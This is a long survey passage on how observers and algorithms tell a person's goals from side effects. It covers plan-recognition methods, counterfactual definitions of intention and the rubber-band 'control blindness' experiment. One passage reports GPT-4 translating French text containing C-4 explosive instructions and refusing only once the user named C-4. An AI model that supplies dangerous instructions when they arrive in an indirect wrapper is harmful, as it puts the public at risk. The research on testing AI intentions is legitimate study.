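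The last column shows the error from the previous section, in which the observer correctly identifies the fish as a goal but adds the smoke. Any plan for dinner and smoke is also a plan for dinner, so getting both in another way can never cost less than getting dinner alone in another way. So when the observer has seen a whole plan that produces both, adding smoke to the goal never lowers the score. In this kitchen, adding smoke raises the score, even though the smoke appeared at step 3. The 2009 test has the same weakness, because the combined goal always passes if the cook's plan is the lowest-cost one for dinner.

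In a single evening, an efficient cook's real goal scores at least 0.5 and nothing can score more than 1, so a side effect can score at most twice as high as the goal. A modest prior in favour of the real goal would outweigh that, but an observer who multiplied the scores over many Fridays would have the same trouble as before.

Ramírez and Geffner accept that the true goal can lose in this way. If the true goal has equally efficient plans that don't fit the observations and another candidate has no such plans, they call the other candidate's higher score "entirely reasonable", because it predicts the observations better. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but when the other candidate is the smell of frying, the higher score shows only that frying is a good way to produce that smell.

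They also approximate by considering only an optimal plan on each side of the comparison. If a goal has four optimal plans and the person follows one of them, the score is 0.5, although counting all four would give 0.25. Correcting this could make dinner score worse against a smell, because someone can cook dinner in many ways and only one or two of them produce the smell.

### Scoring by landmarks

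The cost-difference score requires solving two planning problems for every candidate goal, which can be slow. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, developed a faster method based on *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. Their recogniser finds the landmarks for each candidate and ranks the candidates by the share of their landmarks already achieved. If a goal has several parts, it averages the shares for the parts. In their tests this never took more than about a second, while the cost-difference method took up to about 1,200 seconds.

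In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. After the person takes E off A and puts it on D, the recogniser scores RED at 0.66, SAD at 0.58 and BED at 0.54. RED scores highest because the person has done more of what it requires.

Pereira and colleagues don't report a test on side effects, but the result follows from their definitions. A goal is one of its own landmarks, and all its other landmarks must be true at some point in any plan that reaches it. So once smoke has appeared, every landmark for smoke has been achieved, and smoke has a score of 1. The score can't fall afterwards, because the method never removes a landmark from the achieved list.

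In the kitchen, if we ignore facts that were true at the start and assume that the baked version needs flour too, dinner has three landmarks: floured fish, cooked fish, and fish on the table. After step 3, smoke scores 1 and dinner scores 0. Dinner reaches 1, tying with smoke, only when the cook puts the fish on the table. The cost-difference score starts to count against smoke as soon as she flours the fish, but the landmark score cannot count the later steps against smoke.

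Easier ways of making smoke don't change the landmark score either. If we give the cook back her toaster, the cost-difference score for smoke falls, but the landmark score stays at 1, because it depends almost entirely on the states she has reached rather than on what else she might have done.

Pereira and colleagues prove that the correct goal always ranks highest, "possibly tied with other goals", when the recogniser observes every action and no candidate goal is part of another. The proof allows for ties because a single action can achieve facts that belong to two different goals, which is also how side effects arise. The theorem covers only the finished plan, so it doesn't rule out a wrong ranking at step 3.

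They discuss a related problem, in which the recogniser scores a means as the goal. If a person has to pass through position *d* to reach position *g*, and both are candidate goals, *d* reaches a score of 1 first. The recogniser then ranks *d* above *g* until the person has moved on from *d*.

A second version of their method gives more weight to landmarks that few candidates share. This helps tell RED from BED, but a side effect still scores 1 once all its landmarks have been achieved, whatever the weights.

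Pereira and colleagues also use landmarks to filter the candidates before running the slower cost-difference method. With a threshold of 10%, the filter keeps only candidates within ten percentage points of the leader. After step 3, it would keep smoke and remove dinner, so the cost-difference method would run without dinner on its list. The filter has extra rules for facts that no action can undo, but they don't apply here because an extractor fan can clear the smoke.

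### What the benchmarks leave out

Both methods do well on the standard tests. With a planner that always finds the lowest-cost plan, the cost-difference method had the correct goal among its top candidates in every problem when given at least half the actions. The landmark method returned only the correct goal in every Logistics problem when given all the actions.

These results depend on which candidate goals were listed. Ramírez and Geffner tested six domains, and Pereira and colleagues tested the same six and nine more. In each problem, someone lists the candidates and picks one as the hidden goal. Planning software generates a plan for it, and the recogniser receives some or all of the plan's actions. This table gives the candidates in four of the domains and some other effects of the same plans.

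| Domain | Candidate goals | What else a plan may bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Packages at particular destinations | Trucks and a plane in new places |
| Grid with keys | Keys in particular cells | Unlocked cells, the agent in a new cell |
| Intrusion Detection | Up to three attacks on servers | Scanned ports |
| Kitchen | Breakfast, lunch or dinner | Objects taken out, appliances used |

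The right-hand column includes both means and side effects, but the papers describe neither as candidate goals. Every candidate they describe is something a person in that domain might plausibly want. In the Kitchen domain, for example, the recogniser has to tell breakfast from lunch and dinner, and smoke is not among the candidates. High accuracy on these problems is therefore no evidence of how often a recogniser would mistake a side effect for a goal.

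Intrusion Detection comes closest. Its candidates include combinations of attacks, so a recogniser could infer one more attack than the hacker intended. But the hidden plans are optimal for their goals, so they shouldn't contain an attack that the hacker carried out by accident while pursuing another.

Adding side effects to the lists of candidate goals wouldn't be enough, because the usual accuracy measure counts a problem as correct if the hidden goal is *among* the top candidates, even when a side effect ties with it. Suppose we add the truck's final position to the list for a Logistics problem. At the end, the landmark method would give it the same score as the packages and return both, and its accuracy would still be 100%. The tie would show up only in *spread*, a separate measure of the average number of goals returned.

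### When nobody supplies the list

Pattison and Long faced this problem directly in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*. Their recogniser, AUTOGRAPH, has no list of candidate goals, so any fact that an action can make true might be part of the goal. After each action, AUTOGRAPH raises the probability of facts that have become easier to reach and sets the probability to zero for those that have become harder. A fact that has come true and stays true keeps its probability, since it might be a goal the person has achieved.

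AUTOGRAPH was tested on plans for problems from two planning competitions. In Depots, where trucks deliver packages and hoists stack them, its final answers included 93% of the facts in the true goal, but only 52% of the facts it proposed were part of that goal. In Storage, the figures were 95% and 32%.

Pattison and Long attribute the low figures to the large number of facts that come true during a typical plan when the goal is small. In their example from Depots, a truck stops moving once it has delivered the last package, so AUTOGRAPH proposes its parking place as a goal. The truck always ends up somewhere, but nobody wanted it in that place, which is only a side effect of the delivery.

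AUTOGRAPH's initial probabilities are meant to prevent some of this. It sets them before it sees any behaviour, based on each fact's role in the domain model. A fact that is usually a stage on the way to something else, such as a package being inside a truck, starts with a low probability. This is a reasonable way to screen out means, but it works badly for side effects. A fact that no action requires starts with a very high probability, on the grounds that it is only in the model for someone to achieve. Smoke in a kitchen would be such a fact, since no recipe requires it. Pattison and Long note that some of these facts may be "an uninteresting side-effect of an action", but they still get the high probability.

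Even so, these rough assumptions were often better than the evidence from behaviour. Pattison and Long also skipped all the updates and combined the initial probabilities with the final state of the world. They report that this improved the share of correct facts by about 41% in Depots and 50% in Storage, but worsened the results in a third domain, Driverlog. In Depots and Storage, updating on the observed plan had raised AUTOGRAPH's probabilities for facts that nobody was trying to achieve. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that an observer has to bring some assumptions about what people are likely to want.

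### When the domain model is incomplete

So far the recogniser has had an exact description of what each action does. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) drops this assumption. In its models, an action can have *possible* requirements and effects as well as known ones. For example, lighting a gas burner may or may not require pressing a spark button. With K such uncertainties, there are 2ᴷ possible versions of the world, so ten uncertainties give 1,024.

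The recogniser makes the most optimistic assumptions rather than checking each version. It assumes that every fact an action might make true does become true, and that nothing an action might undo is undone. This makes it easier to find a plan but harder to tell goals from side effects. If heating oil *might* cause smoke, the recogniser assumes the smoke appears, and if switching on a fan *might* clear it, the recogniser assumes the smoke stays. Smoke could then get a full landmark score on an evening when there was none. This again follows from the definitions, and Pereira and Meneguzzi don't report it as a result.

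They also look for landmarks that the usual search misses. That search works backwards from the goal through the requirements of each action, so it would never find smoke when the goal is dinner. The additional test takes a fact that the observed actions made true, removes those actions, and checks whether the goal is still reachable. In a kitchen where the hob is the only way to cook, dinner is impossible without the step that heats the oil, so smoke becomes a landmark for dinner. This helps up to a point, because smoke now counts as progress towards dinner. But if smoke is also a candidate goal, it still scores 1.

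If the model leaves out smoke, the recogniser can't mistake it for a goal, but it also can't identify smoke as the goal when someone does want it.

Pereira and Meneguzzi built their test problems by removing information from the domain models in the existing benchmarks, so their results are no more informative about side effects than the earlier ones. They also assume that the observer's model is incomplete but the person's is complete, so their work doesn't cover a cook who doesn't know about the neighbour's washing. A later section discusses recognisers that allow for a person's false beliefs.

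The model can also come from data. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) extends the work to continuous movement, where a system learns from past observations how actions change the world and uses this to recognise goals. This could fill the gaps that designers leave. But a system that learned from recordings of the kitchen would find that hot oil leads to smoke about as dependably as it leads to fried fish, and it couldn't learn from the recordings which of the two to list as a candidate goal.

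## Counterfactual definitions that separate goals from side effects

The plan recognisers in the previous section had no definition of a goal that would exclude smoke. With a definition that separated a person's goals from the other effects of her actions, a designer would at least know what the recogniser should look for. Philosophers and scientists have been trying to write one since the 1940s.

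### Purpose as a final condition

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose using only what an outside observer can see. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a "final condition", in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement, though orderly, doesn't lead to any particular final condition. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think the interpretation has a basis in fact, at least for voluntary acts. When a person lifts a glass of water to her mouth, she selects the purpose, and the right muscle movements follow.

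Frying fish for dinner leaves fish on the plate, smoke in the air and grease on the hob, and all of these are final conditions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that it is hard to single out the goal of a machine's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor had objected to nearly everything in the original paper, including the statement that a system may reach a final condition. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the related difficulty that a system can be directed at a goal it never reaches. If the cook drops the fish and orders a pizza, the final condition is a pizza, even though the cook's goal was to fry fish.

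The 1943 paper also discusses *negative feedback*, but this doesn't separate goals from side effects, because people can use feedback from a side effect to control what they do. Signals from the goal have to direct purposeful behaviour at some point, and under continuous feedback they keep correcting it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for such correction, but a cook frying fish watches its colour and adjusts the gas. She also heats the oil until it smokes and turns the gas down if the smoke gets thick, although she only uses the smoke to judge how hot the oil is.

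Later writers in this tradition counted a system as goal-directed only if it can reach its goal by different routes and return to it after a disturbance. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl passes both tests, since it rolls back to the bottom from any side. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added further conditions to exclude such cases, but Bedau finds a counterexample to each version he considers, including a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it.

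The haze in the kitchen behaves like the marble. If someone opens a window for a minute, the haze thins, but it thickens again when the window closes because the oil is still smoking. The extractor fan in the first section was a better test because the evidence was the cook's choice to switch it off or leave it on. Later definitions also rely on people's choices, and classify an outcome by whether the person would have chosen differently without that outcome.

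### Removing an outcome from the plan

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished intended outcomes from side effects by their place in a person's planning. A cook who intends to make a fish dinner has to work out where to buy the fish and how much oil she needs, and she can't also plan to be at the cinema at the same time. She may expect the oil to smoke, but she doesn't have to plan how to make that happen, and if she learns that tonight's oil won't smoke, she has no reason to change her plans.

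In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. Their main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man called Hank can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it would kill one person instead.

The calculation starts with an *influence diagram*, a network with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, state nodes represent facts about the world, and utility nodes represent what the agent gains or loses. Arrows show which nodes depend on which. Here the decision to throw the switch determines which track the trolley takes, the track determines who gets hit, and that determines who dies. If Hank wants everyone to live, saving the five is worth 5 to him and the death of the one is worth −1. Throwing the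 switch also has a small negative utility, so he does it only if he has a reason to.

The next step is to find the *optimal policy*, the set of choices with the highest expected utility. In this case it is to throw the switch. The model then finds the *best foreseen outcome*:

F = argmax over ζ of U(ζ) · P(ζ | optimal policy)

Here ζ is a complete description of how things turn out, U(ζ) is its utility, and P(ζ | optimal policy) is its probability if the agent follows the optimal policy. F is an optimistic forecast that leaves out backup plans. If every possible outcome is bad, the formula gives odd results, because a low probability improves a bad outcome's score. This problem doesn't arise in the trolley cases because each policy has only one possible outcome.

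F includes both the rescue of the five and the death of the one, so it doesn't yet separate goals from side effects. To separate them, the model removes some nodes from the diagram and finds the optimal policy again. If the policy changes, and removing fewer of those nodes wouldn't have changed it, the agent intended the outcomes at those nodes.

The table applies the test to the side track, to a variant called the loop track, and to the cook from the earlier calculation who wants only dinner. In the loop variant, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley will kill them unless it hits the man on the loop and stops.

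| Case | Outcome removed | Optimal policy afterwards | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | Saving the five | Leave the switch | Intended |
| Side track | Hitting and killing the one | Throw the switch | Side effect |
| Loop track | Hitting the man | Leave the switch | Intended, as a means |
| Loop track | Killing the man | Throw the switch | Side effect |
| Frying fish | Dinner | Do nothing | Intended |
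| Frying fish | Smoke | Fry | Side effect |

On the loop track, Hank intends to hit the man but not to kill him. This result depends on the diagram having separate nodes for the hit and the death. If a designer used one node for both, removing that node would change the policy, so the death would count as intended. Similarly, if the kitchen diagram had one node for "smoking oil" instead of separate nodes for heat and smoke, the smoke would count as a means to dinner.

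Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a case that tests Bratman's point about future plans. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five. The model infers that she also intends to throw the second switch, because otherwise she would have left the first alone. The researchers expected people to find her action permissible but left the experiment for later work.

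### Guaranteeing the outcome instead

Another way to run the test is to suppose that the outcome would have happened anyway. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent *intends to affect* a set of variables if some other action would have been better once those variables were fixed at the values her own action gives them. As before, the set must be as small as possible.

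The answer depends on which other actions the observer considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, each with an overhead of 1. Daniel picks programme 1, which is worth 8 after overhead. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 9 and he would switch. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, he would stay with programme 1. The test therefore implies that he intends to help only schools, which seems wrong. To address this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the observer choose a *reference set* of alternatives. If the only alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing the schools alone or the clinics alone would not make Daniel give up programme 1, but guaranteeing both would, so the test implies that he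 intends to help both.

The kitchen example has the same problem. Suppose the cook values dinner and smoke at 5 units each, and frying is worth 8 to her. If dinner were guaranteed, burning toast would be worth 9, so she would switch. If smoke were guaranteed, baking would be worth only 7, so she would keep frying. When all four options are considered, then, she intends only dinner, even though she would burn toast just for the smoke. When frying is compared only with doing nothing, she intends both.

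*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. Its basic rule is that someone intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good for them. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage is worth 4, so starting the fire is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. If he could have the payout without the fire, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he intends to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, which is less than 6, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The law sometimes counts an almost certain side effect as *indirectly* intended. Ward and colleagues leave that notion out, so their definition doesn't settle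 how much to blame Bob for the car.

People often act for several reasons at once, and then guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough to change what they do. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7. Keeping the money is worth 4 with one benefit guaranteed and 8 with two, so she will keep it only if at least two are guaranteed. The definition therefore allows an intended outcome to belong to a larger set, provided that no smaller part of the set would have been enough (the *subset-minimality* condition). Each of the three benefits belongs to a pair that meets this condition. Being on the mailing list belongs to no such set, because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

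Subset-minimality also handles side effects that the person enjoys. Suppose the cook values dinner at 5 and smoke at some smaller amount s, the effort of frying subtracts 2, and her only alternative is doing nothing. Frying is then worth 3 + s. If dinner were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 5, which is at least as good as frying when s is no more than 2. In that case, dinner is enough to explain the frying, and the smoke is a side effect. If s is more than 2, doing nothing is as good as frying only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so she intends both. The smoke is therefore intended exactly when she would have fried for the smoke alone. This matches the first section's example of a cook who rather enjoys the smoke but would never light the stove for it.

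Ward and colleagues correct two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, which gets from "intends to affect" a variable to "intends to bring about" a value by picking the best value the variable could take. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies, since the surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived but did not mean the patient to die. But the definition can count an outcome as intended when the agent has no influence over it, and it can miss the real reason for an action if an even better outcome could have happened by luck.

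Ward and colleagues illustrate both faults with a recommendation algorithm that gains utility when a user watches its videos. The user occasionally falls asleep with the app running. This is the best result for the algorithm, but it can't make it happen. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the viewing only on the nights when the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues apply the test separately to each set of background circumstances, so the algorithm intends the viewing only where its choice of video determines whether the user watches. They prove that under their definition an agent's decision is always a cause of whatever the agent intends, at least according to the agent's own beliefs about the world.

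The picture has to be the agent's own because people can only intend what they believe they can bring about. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car through nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and his driving killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him that way. Similarly, the cook can't intend the smell in her neighbour's washing because she doesn't know that her frying affects the washing.

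### When the observer has to infer the desires as well

The garage example assumed that we already know how much Bob values the payout and the car, and the other examples made similar assumptions. An observer usually sees only the action, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine the removal test with Bayes' rule. Their program repeatedly draws a random set of desires for Hank, calculates what he would do and intend, and keeps the draw only if he would have thrown the switch. The probability that he intended the death is the share of kept draws in which he did.

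They compared the model's predictions with the judgements of 100 people who read 11 versions of the side-track story. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, with a single person on at least one track. Hank always threw the switch. Participants judged whether he did so in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he did so in order not to kill the people on the main track, and whether his action was permissible. They also judged whether he thought all lives count equally or only loved ones matter. In every version, more participants thought Hank acted to save than to kill. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The predictions correlated with the judgements at R = 0.97.

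This is an impressive fit, but the removal test contributes very little to it. All 11 versions use the simple side track, where the test classifies the deaths as a side effect if Hank wants the people on that track to live and as intended if he wants them dead. The model's inference about whether he meant to kill them therefore always matches its inference about whether he wanted them dead, which comes from Bayes' rule and the prior.

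The fitted priors give Hank a 10% chance of wanting as many people dead as possible. If he doesn't want that, they give a separate 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. The model also multiplies the value he places on each track by a random factor, so a well-meaning Hank sometimes makes the worse choice. The table shows what these settings imply when the people on the tracks are strangers, ignoring the model's small penalty for throwing the switch. The last column replaces the fitted priors with an even chance, for each track, that he wants the people on it dead.

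| What Hank's action does | Probability he meant to kill, fitted priors | Probability he meant to kill, even priors |
|---|---|---|
| Saves five, kills one | 8% | 58% |
| Saves one, kills one | 19% | 75% |
| Saves one, kills five | 49% | 92% |

With even priors, the observer concludes that a man who saves five people at the cost of one probably meant to kill the one. The diagram and the removal test are the same in both columns. What keeps the model close to human judgement is the assumption that people rarely want others dead. (A later section covers experiments on whether human observers assume good intentions by default.)

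The model also benefits from having another explanation for some of the choices. Hank may follow a norm of putting loved ones first, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. If he kills two strangers to save one stranger, the model's fitted settings give a 29% chance that he meant to kill them. If he does it to save his brother, the chance is only 12%, because loyalty explains a choice that would otherwise suggest malice. A kitchen observer could similarly consider the possibility that the cook fries from habit.

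Each participant judged Hank on single decisions. If he faced the same choice repeatedly, the model would begin to make the error from the kitchen calculation. Because of the model's random factor, someone who wants everyone to live saves the five at the cost of the one about 83% of the time, while someone who wants the five to live and the one to die does so every time. Each throw therefore favours the hypothesis that Hank wants the one to die by 1.2 to 1. The fitted priors start at 19 to 1 against that hypothesis, so it would become the more probable of the two at the seventeenth throw.

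After five fried dinners in the kitchen example, the observer was 79% confident that the cook wanted both dinner and smoke. If we apply the guarantee test to each hypothesis, with doing nothing as the alternative, the observer is also 79% confident that she *intends* the smoke. The test correctly classifies the smoke under each hypothesis but doesn't change how probable each hypothesis is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention relative to an agent's beliefs and utilities, so this isn't a mistake on their part. But it means an observer can't avoid inferring the wrong desires by adopting a better definition of intention.

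The loop track is the best evidence that causal structure matters separately from the prior. The same number of people die as on the side track, and Hank may have the same desires in both cases, yet earlier research found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop. The model can explain this difference by Hank's intention to hit the man on the loop. However, it matches only the direction of those published judgements, and the experiment with 100 people didn't include the loop.

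### Changing what happens and watching the response

Defenders of these definitions can reasonably reply that an observer can use a counterfactual question to decide what experiment to run. To find out whether the cook would still fry if the smoke were guaranteed, the observer can guarantee the smoke and watch.

Ward and colleagues develop this into a second definition, which they call *behavioural*, in contrast to the *subjective* one based on the agent's beliefs and utilities. Under the behavioural definition, an agent intended an outcome if fixing that outcome in the real environment changes what the agent does, subject to the same minimality condition. An observer can apply this definition without knowing the agent's utilities. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent would choose the best available policy after every possible change to the environment, and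 would give up its alternative policy only for a strictly better one.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so it looked as if it was after the coin. It kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, which showed that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved. They count the coin as intended only for the second agent. They note that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible in practice.

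Moving the coin served the same purpose as fitting the extractor fan, because it separated two outcomes that had always occurred together.

Suppose a flatmate burns toast every Friday, so there will be smoke whatever the cook does. A perfectly rational cook who wants both dinner and smoke would keep frying, because with these numbers frying is still slightly better than baking, so her behaviour wouldn't reveal her taste for smoke. A Boltzmann-rational cook who wants both would reveal it, because she would go from baking about one Friday in 400 to about one in four. A cook who wants only dinner bakes one Friday in four with or without the flatmate. Someone who fries every week out of habit, whom the earlier observer mistook for a smoke-lover, would keep frying every week.

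The useful evidence is thus the change in how often she bakes. On the smoky Fridays alone, a cook who wants both and a cook who wants only dinner behave identically, because neither can affect whether there is smoke. A strict reading of the behavioural definition would also go wrong with a cook who chooses partly at random, since she might bake on the first smoky Friday by chance. An observer has to compare many Fridays of each kind, and even then the method will miss a taste for smoke in someone whose habits are too strong to change. (Another later section covers experiments that compare what a person did with the options she passed up.)

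Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They changed the prompt so that an outcome was already guaranteed, and counted any reply with a different meaning as a change in behaviour. In one demonstration, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him not to treat himself and to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

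In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. In a second conversation, the user's question already mentioned a banana, and GPT-4 agreed. In a third, the user mentioned an apple, and GPT-4 still hinted at a banana, so the change in its behaviour was specific to the intended word. If the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first, then moved on, so the test identified a means as well as a goal. These single conversations show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

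The method gives a doubtful answer in the last demonstration. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4's behaviour changed when the user's knowledge no longer depended on its answer, so the definition implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives.

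Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. The case would then resemble that of Louis and the pedestrian, and GPT-4 didn't intend to teach the user anything about explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4, in which case the teaching may have been intended. Under either explanation, the added sentence not only fixed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 believed or how it weighed its aims. To choose between the explanations, an observer would need to know what GPT-4 took the text to be, which the behavioural definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

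## Experiments in which observers take a side effect for the goal

People have to tell goals from side effects every day, and they usually seem to succeed. To measure how often they are right, an experimenter needs to know what the observed person wanted. The easiest method is to give someone a goal in private, film what they do, and ask viewers to guess the goal.

### The rubber-band video

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which observers took a side effect for the goal. The experiment used a demonstration from *perceptual control theory*, which describes purposeful behaviour as acting to keep some perception at a chosen value. William Powers, who founded the theory, described the demonstration in 1973.

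Two people stand at a whiteboard with a small dot in the middle. Each holds a pen inside one loop of a rubber band knotted at its centre into a figure eight. The demonstrator, on the right, moves his pen around. The volunteer, on the left, has been told privately to keep the knot over the dot. Whenever the demonstrator pulls the knot one way, the volunteer has to pull about as far the other way, so the volunteer's pen draws a mirror image of the demonstrator's line. In the video, the finished drawing looks a bit like two kangaroos boxing. Keeping the knot over the dot is the volunteer's goal, moving the pen is the means, and the kangaroos are a side effect.

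Viewers watched the 32-second video and wrote down what they thought the demonstrator had told the volunteer to do. Very few got it right.

| Study | Viewers | Named the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1: visitors to university open days | 102 | 0 |
| 2: online, people who hadn't seen the demonstration before | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| 3: open-day visitors told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| 3: open-day visitors told to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 (10%) |

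Most viewers (94% in Study 1 and 84% in Study 2) named something the volunteer was not trying to do. Some thought the volunteer had to draw a horse or a map of Crete. Others thought the task was to copy the demonstrator, do the opposite of what he did, or stop him from drawing. Willett and colleagues call this *control blindness*, because viewers noticed the effects of the volunteer's actions but missed the outcome the volunteer was controlling.

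After answering, viewers in the first two studies read that "one answer" was to keep the knot over the dot, and then watched the video again. Most (75% in Study 1 and 68% in Study 2) rated this explanation 4 or 5 out of 5 for likelihood. This suggests they could recognise the goal but had not thought of it. However, no comparison group read a false explanation, so we don't know how many would have accepted any answer the experimenters offered.

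The designers of the plan recognisers discussed earlier gave them a list of candidate goals that included the true one and left out side effects. The viewers had to think of candidates themselves, and they usually came up with side effects and missed the goal. Asking an open question may have made the task harder, but Willett and colleagues cite two earlier studies of tracking movements in which people chose from a set of options and most still chose wrongly.

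The paper has some errors in its counts. It gives the size of Study 1 as both 102 and 104. It also gives the 75% who found the true goal believable as 87 people, which doesn't fit either total. The occupations listed for Study 2 add up to 226 people instead of 236. These errors don't affect the main result. If Study 1 had 102 viewers, 35 of the 384 viewers across the three studies named the true goal, or about 9%.

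Study 3 tested whether people missed the goal because they were looking in the wrong place. Willett and colleagues conclude that this wasn't the reason, since watching the knot didn't help. The evidence is fairly weak. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time), viewers told to watch the knot rated how much they watched it at only 4.8 on average, and how much they watched the pen at 4.3. The groups were also small, and the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 16.

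The setting also encouraged the mistake. People who move pens on a whiteboard are nearly always writing or drawing, so a sensible observer would start with a high prior for drawing and a very low one for holding a knot still. The video therefore shows that people can be badly wrong when the goal is unusual and the side effect looks like a common goal, but we can't tell from it how often they misjudge the goals of cooks, commuters or shoppers.

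Willett and colleagues relate their finding to a bias that the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed in 2008, a tendency to explain behaviour as intentional even when it isn't. Someone with this bias is too ready to think, for example, that a guest who knocks over a glass meant to do it. The bias might explain why viewers looked for a purpose in the kangaroos, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteer *was* acting on purpose. Viewers who said that the volunteer was trying to draw were right that there was a goal but picked the wrong outcome as that goal. An observer with no general bias towards intentional explanations could make the same mistake.

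### What the computer model establishes

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model of the volunteer to show that the shape was a side effect. The model has one controller for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement. Each controller compares the position of the knot, k, with a target position, r, and adjusts the position of the volunteer's pen, v, in small steps:

new v = v + s · (G · (r − k) − v)

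Here s sets how quickly the pen responds and G, the *gain*, sets how strongly it responds to an error. The position of the knot is the sum of the two pens' positions, so k = v + d, where d is the position of the demonstrator's pen. Once the pen has settled, its position is

v = G / (1 + G) · (r − d)

If the target is the dot, at position 0, and G is 9, the volunteer's pen ends up at −0.9d. When the demonstrator pulls 10 units to the right, the volunteer pulls 9 units to the left and the knot moves only 1 unit from the dot. With a higher gain, the volunteer's line mirrors the demonstrator's more closely.

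Willett and colleagues fed the demonstrator's movements from the video into the model and adjusted s, G and r in each direction to fit the volunteer's movements. The model's pen traced almost the same shape as the volunteer's, with a correlation of 0.98 and a typical error of about 3% of the range of movement. The model contains no description of the shape, so the fit shows that someone who cares only about the knot will produce the kangaroos anyway.

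The best-fitting target was slightly away from the dot. Willett and colleagues attribute this to the volunteer's viewing angle, from which the knot could look as if it was over the dot when it was a little to one side. (They describe the vertical offset as above the dot in one sentence and below it in another.) People control what they perceive, which may differ from what an outside observer measures.

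They go further and claim that the model shows the knot was the volunteer's *only* goal. The fit can't show this. If we replace k with v + d, the model's equation becomes

new v = v + s(1 + G) · (G / (1 + G) · (r − d) − v)

This describes someone who watches the demonstrator's pen, ignores the knot, and follows a slightly shrunken mirror image of the pen's movements after a short delay. The two volunteers would make the same movements, so viewers who answered "do the opposite of the person on the right" had found a goal that explains the movements as well as the true one does. We know it is wrong only because we know what the demonstrator told the volunteer. Willett and colleagues count this answer as the same kind of mistake as "draw a kangaroo", but "draw a kangaroo" is a much worse explanation, because the volunteer's kangaroo would have to mirror the demonstrator's line by coincidence.

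To test whether a volunteer is holding the knot in place or mirroring the pen, someone could push the knot aside with a finger while the demonstrator keeps still. A volunteer who was holding the knot in place would move to bring it back, and one who was mirroring the pen would not move.

### Pushing on an outcome to see whether the person restores it

Pushing the knot is an example of the *test for the controlled variable*, which Powers described in the 1970s. The test is a measurement based on the idea that people defend their goals against disturbances. The psychologist Richard Marken, who co-wrote the rubber-band paper, was writing about Powers's theory by 1982.

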